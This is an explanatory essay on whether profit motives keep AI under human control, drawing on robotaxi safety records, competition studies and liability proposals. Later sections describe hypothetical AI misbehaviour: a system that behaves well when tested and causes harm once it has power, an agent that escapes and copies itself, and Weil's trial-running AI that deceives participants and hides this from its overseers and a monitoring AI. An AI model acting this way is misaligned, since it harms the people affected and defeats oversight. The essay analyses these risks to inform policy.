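# Will Commercial Incentives Keep Continuously Trained AI Under Human Control?

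## The argument that profit keeps AI under human control

The market argument is that developers seeking profit will keep artificial intelligence (AI) under human control, because buyers pay only for tools that do what they want. Economists, computer scientists and AI executives have all made versions of it, often in reply to fears that advanced AI will escape human control. Control here means people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, and to keep it within what they authorised it to do. People rarely have to think about whether a lift or a spreadsheet is under control. AI raises the question again because nobody writes out its behaviour line by line, and some products keep changing after people buy them.

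### How a model gets its behaviour

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input, such as a question or a camera image. Changing the weights changes the model's behaviour. Training is the search for weights that work. A computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × (∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as that weight rises, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this adjustment many times with more examples.

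Much useful behaviour has no single right output to compare with, so developers train it with reinforcement learning. The model tries an action, a program gives it a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A program that plays draughts can be scored on games won. A chatbot's answers have no such clear measure, so companies ask people to judge them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that a large group of people say which of the model's answers are better, and the company trains the model towards their combined ratings. He found the result a little opaque, since the only explanation for any answer is then the average opinion of a thousand or so raters. Anthropic also trains its models to follow explicit written principles, which he thought made them easier to control.

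A developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer is a company that builds the model into its own product or work, such as a bank that uses one to answer questions on its help page. The user is the person who types the question. An agent is an AI system that takes many actions towards a goal with little human input between them. For example, it might find a flight, pay for it and move a meeting that clashes with it.

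### The five steps

Hardly anyone sets out the market argument in full. Put together from its various versions, it runs like this:

1. Developers build what earns profit.
2. Buyers pay for tools that do what they want.
3. Losing control of a product costs its developer more than preventing the loss.
4. Rivalry strengthens all this, because buyers can switch.
5. It still holds for a product that keeps training on ever more data.

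If every step holds, human control comes as a by-product of ordinary selling.

The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to making the whole argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), his response to a 2023 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for a six-month moratorium on AI progress. He calls the most likely future "lawful capitalism". In that future, many organisations supply many AI systems, change is fast but mostly gradual, and law and competition together push suppliers towards systems that behave lawfully and give customers more of what they want than the alternatives do.

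Most writers take step 1 for granted. Matthew Barnett defends something close to it in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a January 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks that market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' own values will, and that they already did so with GPT-4, the OpenAI model then on sale. He rejects the idea that everything depends on the intentions of whichever team first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can do, and does not expect AGI to arrive in a single decisive moment. He lists developments that could give developers' values more influence. Economies of scale may leave only a few firms, a government might take over AI development and run it as a monopoly, and developers may grow rich enough to have outsized political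 power. He gives these points some weight but still expects developers' values to play a relatively minor part. Step 1 would fail if profit did not decide what developers build, for instance because a state or a founder with other aims decided instead.

Sellers themselves like to cite step 2. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Dario Amodei said in an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a talk at Stanford's business school that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses (transcript in McDowell, 2026). She said businesses are averse to risk, and none of them wants Claude, the company's model, to make more things up. Until recently she saw safety and revenue as completely in line, but she now sees a tension because customers want new models sooner than the company is ready to release them.

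Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a forecast on the same observation. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. They expect market forces to be the main cause, because badly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They use "control" to mean measures that fall between having a person approve every action and leaving safety to the model, such as periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt the system past a set threshold, and access rights no wider than the task requires. They think requiring approval for every action would either turn into rubber-stamping or make a product lose out to less safe ones. They write that companies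 will still be tempted to hand AI systems ever larger tasks from end to end, but that the added risk will hold them back. As evidence that a market can reward safety, they note that the more careful self-driving car companies have fared better. They say their forecast describes what they take to be the median outcome and leaves out military AI, and they want regulation to strengthen the market's effect. Step 2 fails if buyers can't recognise a tool that does what they want, or won't pay for it in preference to one that doesn't.

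Step 3 compares the cost of a control measure with the loss it can be expected to prevent. If a measure costs a developer *c* and lowers the probability of a serious failure by *p*, and such a failure would cost the developer *L*, the measure is worth buying when *c* is smaller than *p* × *L*. For example, a hypothetical $10 million measure that lowers the probability of failure by one percentage point is worth buying if the failure would cost the developer more than $1 billion. Hanson thinks that both the cost of control and the cost of failure favour control. He writes in Quillette that monitoring and testing are cheap, and that the organisations that make AI systems are liable for the damage and embarrassment those systems cause. He adds that when a system's values turn out wrong, its makers and their customers "mostly pay the price", so both have good reason to keep checking. He compares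 the worst cases to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners, which are bad for those involved but usually don't affect the rest of the world. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers a more memorable version, although he is better known for warning about AI than for defending the market. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he imagines a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. He writes that one such robot would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business. Careful manufacturers would go under along with the careless one, so each has a stake in the others' standards as well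 as its own. Step 3 holds as long as the developer's own share of the expected damage exceeds the cost of preventing it.

Step 4 covers two mechanisms. Barnett relies on customers leaving. He argues that companies usually cater to what customers want, and that those that don't generally lose to companies that do. Hanson likewise expects the best AI system in each area to have many competitors of similar ability. Dario Amodei hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which firms try to outdo one another on safety. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that he thinks the way his company competes can start one. In this race, firms raise their standards because a competitor has raised its own, perhaps before any customer has left over a bad product. Step 4 fails if buyers can't switch easily or if better control isn't what wins them over.

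The remaining step, step 5, concerns continuous training, which means repeatedly updating a model's weights after release with data from its use. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, supplies the reasoning for this step in his 2018 Scientific American essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, although he argues from how machines learn and barely mentions profit. He writes that AI systems "have no will of their own". People set the goal, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport. The system has a lot of freedom in how it reaches the goal and improves with experience, but the goal stays the same. The learning process discards solutions that make no progress towards the goal, and people can check that the result is what they asked for and that the system kept to limits such as the rules of the road.

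On this view, more data means better service. Domingos expects people to have a "digital double" within a decade or so, a model that learns from all the data its owner generates. It would read every book on Amazon and recommend a few, haggle over a car, and go on millions of simulated dates, learning from its owner's reactions to each. Barnett makes a related claim about capability. He thinks many of his readers picture a "narrow" AI shaped by markets, followed by a "general" AI that isn't. He advises them to drop the second stage and expect markets to keep shaping AI as it becomes more general. Step 5 fails if the goals and limits people checked before release no longer hold after the product has trained on new data.

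### Four possible masters

Step 2 does not specify who "they" are in "what they want". An AI product could answer to at least four parties: its user, its deployer, its developer and the public.

Domingos warns his readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to get them to the airport on time at all costs. Suppose a taxi firm owns the car and licenses its driving software from the company that trained it. The passenger is then the user, the taxi firm the deployer, the software company the developer, and everyone else on the road the public. If the car runs two red lights to arrive on time, it has obeyed the passenger but endangered the public, and probably failed the taxi firm, which gets the fine. If the taxi firm sets the car to prefer toll roads that pay the firm a commission, the car obeys the firm and the passenger pays the tolls. If the developer has capped the speed well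 below the legal limit to protect its accident record, the car drives as the developer trained it to, but the passenger misses the flight and the taxi firm loses a customer.

The writers above differ on who would control AI. For Hanson, an AI system's values come roughly from the organisations that make it and the customers who use it, and the law protects the public. Barnett names customers and regulators. Domingos mostly writes "we", but he separates users from companies when he discusses advertising. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin once said that the company wanted to be "the third half of your brain", and Domingos doubts that anyone would want part of their brain to be funded by showing them ads. He suggests that people entrust their digital doubles to a new kind of company with fewer conflicts of interest, or to a data union that they form themselves.

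Daniela Amodei gave a similar example from the recent past in the talk that McDowell published. She said the founders of social media companies never set out to cause eating disorders among teenage girls, but picked metrics that would give them rapid growth and built towards those. At the same event, she explained that Anthropic has decided not to run ads in Claude partly because people tell AI tools things more personal than anything they would post on Instagram (*Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, The Stanford Daily, 2026).

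### Alignment by default

People who work on AI risk often discuss a related idea, "alignment by default". Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. It differs from control, which concerns whether people can stop the system, whatever its goals are. John Wentworth's 2020 post *Alignment By Default* used the phrase for a purely technical possibility in which deep learning, the method behind today's models, keeps improving with more data and computing power, researchers use whatever seems to work, and the result happens to be aligned. He put the chance of that at about 10%.

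A contributor to an online forum on AI safety has since split the phrase into three claims, from the strongest to the weakest. The first, alignment by default *techniques*, is that the ordinary ways of training and deploying AI are enough, without special methods. The second, alignment by default *market*, is that those techniques alone might fall short, but companies competing to sell useful and reliable products close the gap. The third, alignment by default *government*, is that techniques and competition are enough when combined with familiar regulation, such as liability law, safety standards and audits. The contributor gave probabilities of about 15% to techniques, 30% to the market and 20% to government, leaving 35% for the possibility that the world needs something more unusual.

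These are one contributor's guesses, and the contributor called them rough and the categories blurry. The four figures add up to 100%, so they are best read as mutually exclusive outcomes. The 30% is the chance that techniques fall short *and* markets make up the difference. On that reading, the chance of success is 45% without government and 65% with ordinary government. Another reader of the post would have ranked plain techniques above both markets and government, on the grounds that regulation, unlike markets, rewards harmless products.

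The market argument belongs with the second claim, although few of its defenders rely on that claim alone. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill the gaps the market leaves, and Hanson relies on liability law from the start, so their arguments also rest partly on the third claim. Barnett's post doesn't fit any of the three. He assumes that the technical problems of alignment have been solved and asks whose wishes will then shape the systems that companies sell.

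## How markets reward tools that serve their buyers

The claim that buyers get tools that do what they want, and that competition makes this more reliable, depends on buyers rejecting products that fail. Suppose a driver fits a new windscreen wiper and it leaves streaks in the first heavy rain. Since she chose it herself, she knows which brand to blame, and she asks for a refund or buys another brand next time. If enough drivers do the same, the maker improves the blade or goes out of business.

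A manufacturer doesn't have to care about drivers to serve them. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay on where profit and human welfare diverge, compares American wiper blades with Soviet ones, which were so hard to replace that thieves took them off cars. Soviet factories could make good blades, but planners lacked the information and the incentive to supply enough spares. In a market, prices provide both. When a stormy season breaks more blades, drivers buy more, the price rises, and manufacturers make more.

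### Four conditions

The driver tries the product, notices a defect, blames the maker, and switches or sues. The maker then corrects the product or fails. A few changes to the example show what each step needs.

If the blade cleared her windscreen by flinging dirty water at cyclists, she might never complain, because the harm would fall on someone else. If it scratched the glass too finely for her to see, she would go on buying it. If the streaks could have come from the blade, the glass or the washer fluid, she might replace the wrong thing. And if the blade worked in every drizzle and came off in a storm at full speed, she might not live to choose another brand. The process therefore needs four conditions:

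1. The harm falls on the buyer.
2. The buyer can see the defect.
3. The buyer can trace it to the maker.
4. The defect shows before the damage is irreversible.

A market can be weak even if none of these conditions fails outright, because the first three multiply. Suppose a defect does damage worth *D*. Buyers bear a share *h* of it, notice a share *v* of what they bear, and trace a share *t* of what they notice to the maker. The damage they hold against the maker is then *h* × *v* × *t* × *D*. If each share is one half, buyers hold only an eighth of the damage against the maker, which reduces its incentive to fix anything. The fourth condition, timing, determines how much damage can still be avoided once buyers react. Lawsuits can widen the first condition, since people who never bought the product can sue too.

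The painkiller OxyContin, the main example of market failure in *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, met the first condition and failed the second and fourth. Patients could feel the pain relief at once, but many couldn't see the addiction coming, and Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer, played down the risk. Doctors kept prescribing the drug and pharmacies kept dispensing it. McKinsey consultants proposed paying distributors a rebate for each overdose by a patient they had supplied. By the time the correction came, with Purdue bankrupt and the company and its owners agreeing to pay around $7 billion, opioid overdoses had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans.

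One reader of the essay replied that the market had worked, since it supplied what consumers showed they wanted, and that the problem was that what people want can differ from what is good for them. Either way, the case is a problem for the market argument, which implies only that buyers get what they will pay for.

### Four self-driving car companies

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Alphabet's Waymo had a reputation for a strong safety culture and expanded cautiously, while General Motors' Cruise expanded more aggressively. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety. When they wrote in 2025, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close, and Uber had sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause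 these outcomes, though they thought it too early to say how much Tesla's attitude would hurt the company.

One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Cruise lasted longer. Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes the crash that led to its closure. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over. The car did not detect her underneath it. It was programmed to pull over after a collision, so it drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits, its chief executive and several other leaders resigned, and General Motors wound it down. Cruise eventually admitted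 responsibility and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

The woman had not bought a ride, and a state agency took the cars off the road, so this was not a case of customers leaving for a competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role "small but helpful", which is hard to reconcile with their statement that losing its licence was a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind Waymo. The case supports their claim that careless companies did worse, but much of the punishment came from a regulator.

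Waymo has by far the best-documented record. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Their rate of injury crashes, regardless of fault, was 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower. Waymo adjusts the human figures to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, and raises the human injury count to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. It concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

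Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept only crashes an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

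Raw crash counts can give a different impression. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, but it had also put many more cars on the road (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). Experts told the Times that the data still reflect limited operating conditions.

Waymo is doing well commercially. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, the company's busiest month in the state, though its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

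### The school-bus recall

Waymo has a good crash record, but its cars developed an awkward fault in autumn 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars began to stop for these buses and then drive on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and the car would move off.

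On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected what the company later identified as the first case. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it decided to call the update a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Much of the outside evidence came from Austin's school buses. Good Morning America reported that cameras on the buses had filmed Waymo's cars, and the school district counted at least 19 incidents. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of them happened after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about software updates. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were arriving at and leaving school. On 24 November, Topka, an NHTSA official,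 asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The fix may not have fully worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company said the fix was in place (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board had begun its own investigation earlier that year, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

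The recall meets three of the four conditions. Cameras made the fault visible, anyone could see whose car it was, and the warning came before a car hit a child at a bus stop. It fails the fourth because the danger was to schoolchildren, while passengers may have got home sooner. Riders had little reason to stop using the service, so the pressure to fix the fault came from a school district, the police and a regulator.

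Waymo has had other faults since. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Slotkin recounts that in June 2026 the company recalled its software again and suspended highway driving after several cars entered stretches closed for construction. Both faults endangered the car and anyone inside it, so Waymo's interests were closer to its riders'.

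### What riders can know about Tesla

Tesla fits the pattern least well. It has neither closed nor sold its self-driving business. It sells driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in which, according to US federal filings, one of the two systems was switched on. The filings don't establish that the system caused the crashes, and redactions limit what outsiders can learn about them.

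The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight reported crashes in less than two months of public rides, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, citing the trade site Electrek. Four happened at very low speed in the driverless service and hurt nobody. The other four involved cars with a test driver, and one of these crashes happened at 53 mph on a highway. Tesla withheld its descriptions of those four as confidential business information, so the public can't tell who was at fault.

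Tesla claims zero injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. The figure excludes miles driven with a safety monitor in the car, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article its publisher produced with AI. Even if accurate, the figure doesn't show whether Tesla or Waymo is safer. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would mean only about two in that distance, and Tesla's robotaxis drive mostly on slow streets in limited areas.

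A rider would struggle to pick the safer driverless taxi. American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and in its July 2026 study IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise but couldn't calculate how often its cars crashed. Buyers can learn a little from a company's silence, since a firm with a good record gains by publishing it, but a new firm that has driven too few miles to prove anything may also keep quiet.

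Four companies are also a small sample, and commercial strength may be partly a cause of caution rather than a result of it. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Only a company with a rich and patient owner can spend eleven years getting ready, and the owner's money may explain both Waymo's caution and its lead. Careful companies did fare better in this industry, but there is little evidence that customers made them careful.

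### Races to the bottom

Other industries went the opposite way for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list American steamboats in the nineteenth century, mining and meatpacking in the nineteenth and early twentieth, and garment factories and aviation in the early twentieth. They argue that companies in each of these industries could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety, and that customers and workers found safety hard to judge.

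The four conditions failed in different ways. The Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire killed 146 garment workers in New York in 1911, but the people who bought the factory's blouses bore none of that risk, and the building's locked doors didn't affect the quality of the blouses. Coal buyers were just as far removed from the harm to miners. Meat buyers did bear the harm, but they couldn't see contamination, and a family that fell ill days later could rarely tell which packer was responsible. Steamboat passengers also bore the harm. A boiler explosion was obvious and easy to trace to a particular boat, but passengers couldn't judge the boiler before boarding and learned of a defect only through a fatal explosion.

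If one firm in such a market pays for fire escapes or better boilers and customers can't tell the difference, it has higher costs and no extra revenue. Its competitors can undercut it, so even an owner who wants to be careful comes under pressure to stop spending on safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor say these races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their own safety practices. A regulator can set standards and inspect firms, make them liable for what goes wrong, or require labels and certificates so that buyers can see what they are getting. Labels restore the second condition, and liability compensates when the first fails. Because the rules apply to every firm, careful firms also no longer lose out to careless ones.

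Social media has been cited as an example of a market that regulators haven't corrected. The algorithms that choose what appears in a feed are a kind of AI, and people have blamed them for many social ills. Even so, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. After a car crash, people can usually identify a product failure fairly easily, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But if a teenager becomes depressed after two years on several apps, nobody can say with confidence whether any of them contributed, or which, and researchers still disagree about the general effect. Advertisers, not users, also pay for most of these services, and they don't see a product failure when an unhappy user keeps scrolling.

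Narayanan and Kapoor add that transport has had over a century to develop its safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people didn't think manufacturers were responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

### Measured effects of competition

Historical examples can't separate the effect of competition from other influences, but economists have tried to measure it where some places had more competition than others, or where competition increased at a known time.

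In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues (2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 2003 to 2010 in New York State, where private garages do the testing and the state limits what they can charge. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The buyer is the driver, who wants a pass, but everyone else breathes the exhaust. More competition made the garages better at serving their customers and the tests less effective at keeping dirty cars off the road.

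Credit ratings are similar. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied how ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They compared industries and periods with different Fitch market shares. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less accurately. An issuer can see at once whether its rating is favorable, but investors may need years to find out whether it was accurate.

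English hospitals are an example of competition helping patients. In 2006 the government began letting patients choose where to have planned treatment, while fixing the prices hospitals received. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many others nearby with those that had few, before and after the change. Where patients had more hospitals to choose from, death rates fell more and stays became shorter, with no increase in spending. The comparison assumes that outcomes in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change, which no study of this kind can prove.

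An earlier experiment with competition in the same health service had the opposite result. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts with local purchasers and could compete on price, and nobody published their death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that where competition was stronger, more patients died after heart attacks, while waiting times fell. It concluded that hospitals had let quality fall where buyers couldn't observe it in order to shorten the waiting times that buyers did see.

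Competition seems to make firms work harder on whatever the paying customer can see and wants, which may explain why these results appear to conflict. Patients in 2006 wanted to get better, and because prices were fixed, hospitals couldn't attract them by charging less. Drivers wanted a certificate and bond issuers wanted a good rating, and competing firms gave them those too. Strong competition could therefore make AI products more obedient to their buyers while increasing the danger to everyone else.

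### Would an AI system out of control meet the conditions?

Some failures of control would clearly drive buyers away. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, the company suffers the loss, notices it the same morning and knows whose product it was using, so the agent wouldn't sell for long. But suppose the agent finishes its work faster by breaking into another firm's computers. The buyer gets the work done, and the harm falls on a stranger, as it did with the school buses.

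Buyers may also miss a defect that testing missed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could draw on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. A hospital that bought the tool and trusted its alerts had no easy way to discover this. Failures can also be hard to trace. If a bank's help page gives a customer ruinous advice, she will blame the bank, which must then work out whether the fault lay in its own instructions or in the developer's model.

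People disagree most about the fourth condition. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears of runaway AI by arguing that small failures will give early warning. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system has to behave well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* makes a similar argument about robotaxis. A human driver who illegally passes a school bus may not learn from it, whereas one software update can correct thousands of cars.

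Waymo's history partly supports this. The company opened in one city at a time and stopped highway driving when its cars made mistakes there. But one update can put the same defect into thousands of cars, as the August 2025 release did. Waymo took eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident to finish updating its cars with a fix, and a year later the regulator still wasn't sure the fix had worked. Eight weeks was soon enough because each incident involved one car and one bus and nobody was hit, but it would be far too long for a fault that spread between computers.

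Early warnings also help only if small failures have the same causes as large ones. A robot that takes instructions too literally will do so even in a corner shop, so its owners find out while the stakes are low. Other failures have no small version. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. The company behind it might go out of business, which they admit would be little consolation. They also consider an agent that escapes from an obscure deployer and copies itself. In both cases, any market penalty for the company would come after the damage was done.

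The hardest case for the early-warning reply is a system that behaves well during testing and causes harm only once it has enough power to do so. Its good record on minor tasks would then be a reason to trust it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They consider this an engineering problem, and point out that researchers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch deception. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. If they are right that inspection can catch deception, the warning will come from work inside the developer that buyers can't see and that the developer has to decide to pay for.

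## Which losses a developer has to pay for

Inspecting a model for deception takes researchers, computing power and time, and the delay may let a rival get ahead. A developer that wants profit will accept those costs only to avoid a larger loss. In step 3 of the market argument, this means the cost *c* has to be smaller than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the cut in the probability of a failure and *L* is the developer's own loss from it. But *L* can't keep growing with the size of the disaster, because a company can't lose more than it has.

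Let *H* be the total harm and *A* everything the company could lose, including the value of its future profits. Suppose the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes. It then has a financial reason to spend on control when

*p* × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*

where min(*H*, *A*) means whichever of the two is smaller.

A hypothetical safety measure that lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to society, but only $9 billion to a firm that can lose at most $900 billion. The firm would adopt the measure if it cost $2 billion but not if it cost $20 billion, even though society would still come out $30 billion ahead. If monitoring and testing are cheap, as Hanson claims, the cap on losses rarely changes what a developer does, even when the possible disaster is enormous.

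The formula assumes that a firm's only loss is the damages it pays. Losing customers can hurt a firm far more, as in Russell's story of a robot that cooks a family's cat and destroys its industry. The formula can also overstate the loss. If victims have only an even chance of proving who harmed them, the firm in the example expects to pay $4.5 billion instead of $9 billion.

### When a company can't pay

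Lawyers call people or firms "judgment proof" if they can't pay the damages they owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000. He may therefore take too little care, and may take up a dangerous activity he should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

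In his model, the best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*, where *x* is spending on care and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that spending. A firm that has to pay for any accident, but whose assets *A* are less than *H*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead (leaving aside any dislike of risk). Suppose that spending *x* billion dollars reduces the probability of the $5 trillion disaster to 10% ÷ (1 + *x*). The best spending for society is then about $21.4 billion, which leaves a probability of 0.45%. The firm with $900 billion to lose spends only about $8.5 billion, which leaves a probability of 1.05%, more than twice as high.

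The size of the harm matters more than whether AI causes it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. The same firm would count all the damage from another Katrina but less than 6% of the cost of another pandemic.

Victims would probably collect much less than the owners lose, because most of an AI company's value lies in expected future profits, which few people would pay much for after a disaster. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a large enough catastrophe would either bankrupt the company or leave no working legal system to enforce an award.

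Executives would be among the victims of such a catastrophe, so they have a reason to prevent it even without the threat of a lawsuit. But an executive who accepts a small risk to his own life for a large gain also accepts it for everyone else, and he may honestly underestimate the risk. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks managers tend to disregard extreme risks altogether. In *How Should AI Liability Work?* he concludes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against them.

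### Charging for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, Weil and Hanson both want courts to charge more for smaller ones that resemble them.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system willing to do this might have waited for a chance to do something worse. If a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, and Weil would add that sum as punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

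American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. The award here would be 200 times the harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. A jury would also have to quantify a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, when they know less.

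His arithmetic also leaves out the developer's uncertainty. When it decides whether to deploy the system, it doesn't know whether a near miss will occur or whether anyone will win a case over it. If it puts the chance of both happening at one in ten, it expects to pay $200 million for a risk that Weil values at $2 billion. To give it the full incentive, the jury would have to award $20 billion over a trial that did $10 million of harm.

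Hanson's version replaces the jury's estimate with a formula. *Foom Liability* is his response to the fear that an AI system could improve itself very quickly ("foom"), hide what it is doing from its owners and then overpower them. He reasons that for each such disaster there should be many failed attempts, in which the system tries to hide its plans and gets caught, or breaks free and turns out to be too weak to do much. When an AI system harms someone, its owners would owe

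*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose *M* (an amount above zero) and *F* (a multiplier above one). *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it handled a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people on purpose
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
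- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that wasn't its owners'

In Weil's clinical trial, the system acted as an agent and deceived people, and its owners arguably monitored it badly, so *N* is 3. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, they would owe $297 million. *F* would have to be nearly 6 to reach Weil's figure of about $2 billion. The formula is easier for a court to apply than an estimate of a hypothetical catastrophe, but lawmakers still have to make a difficult judgement when they choose *F*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, said he could see the plan helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

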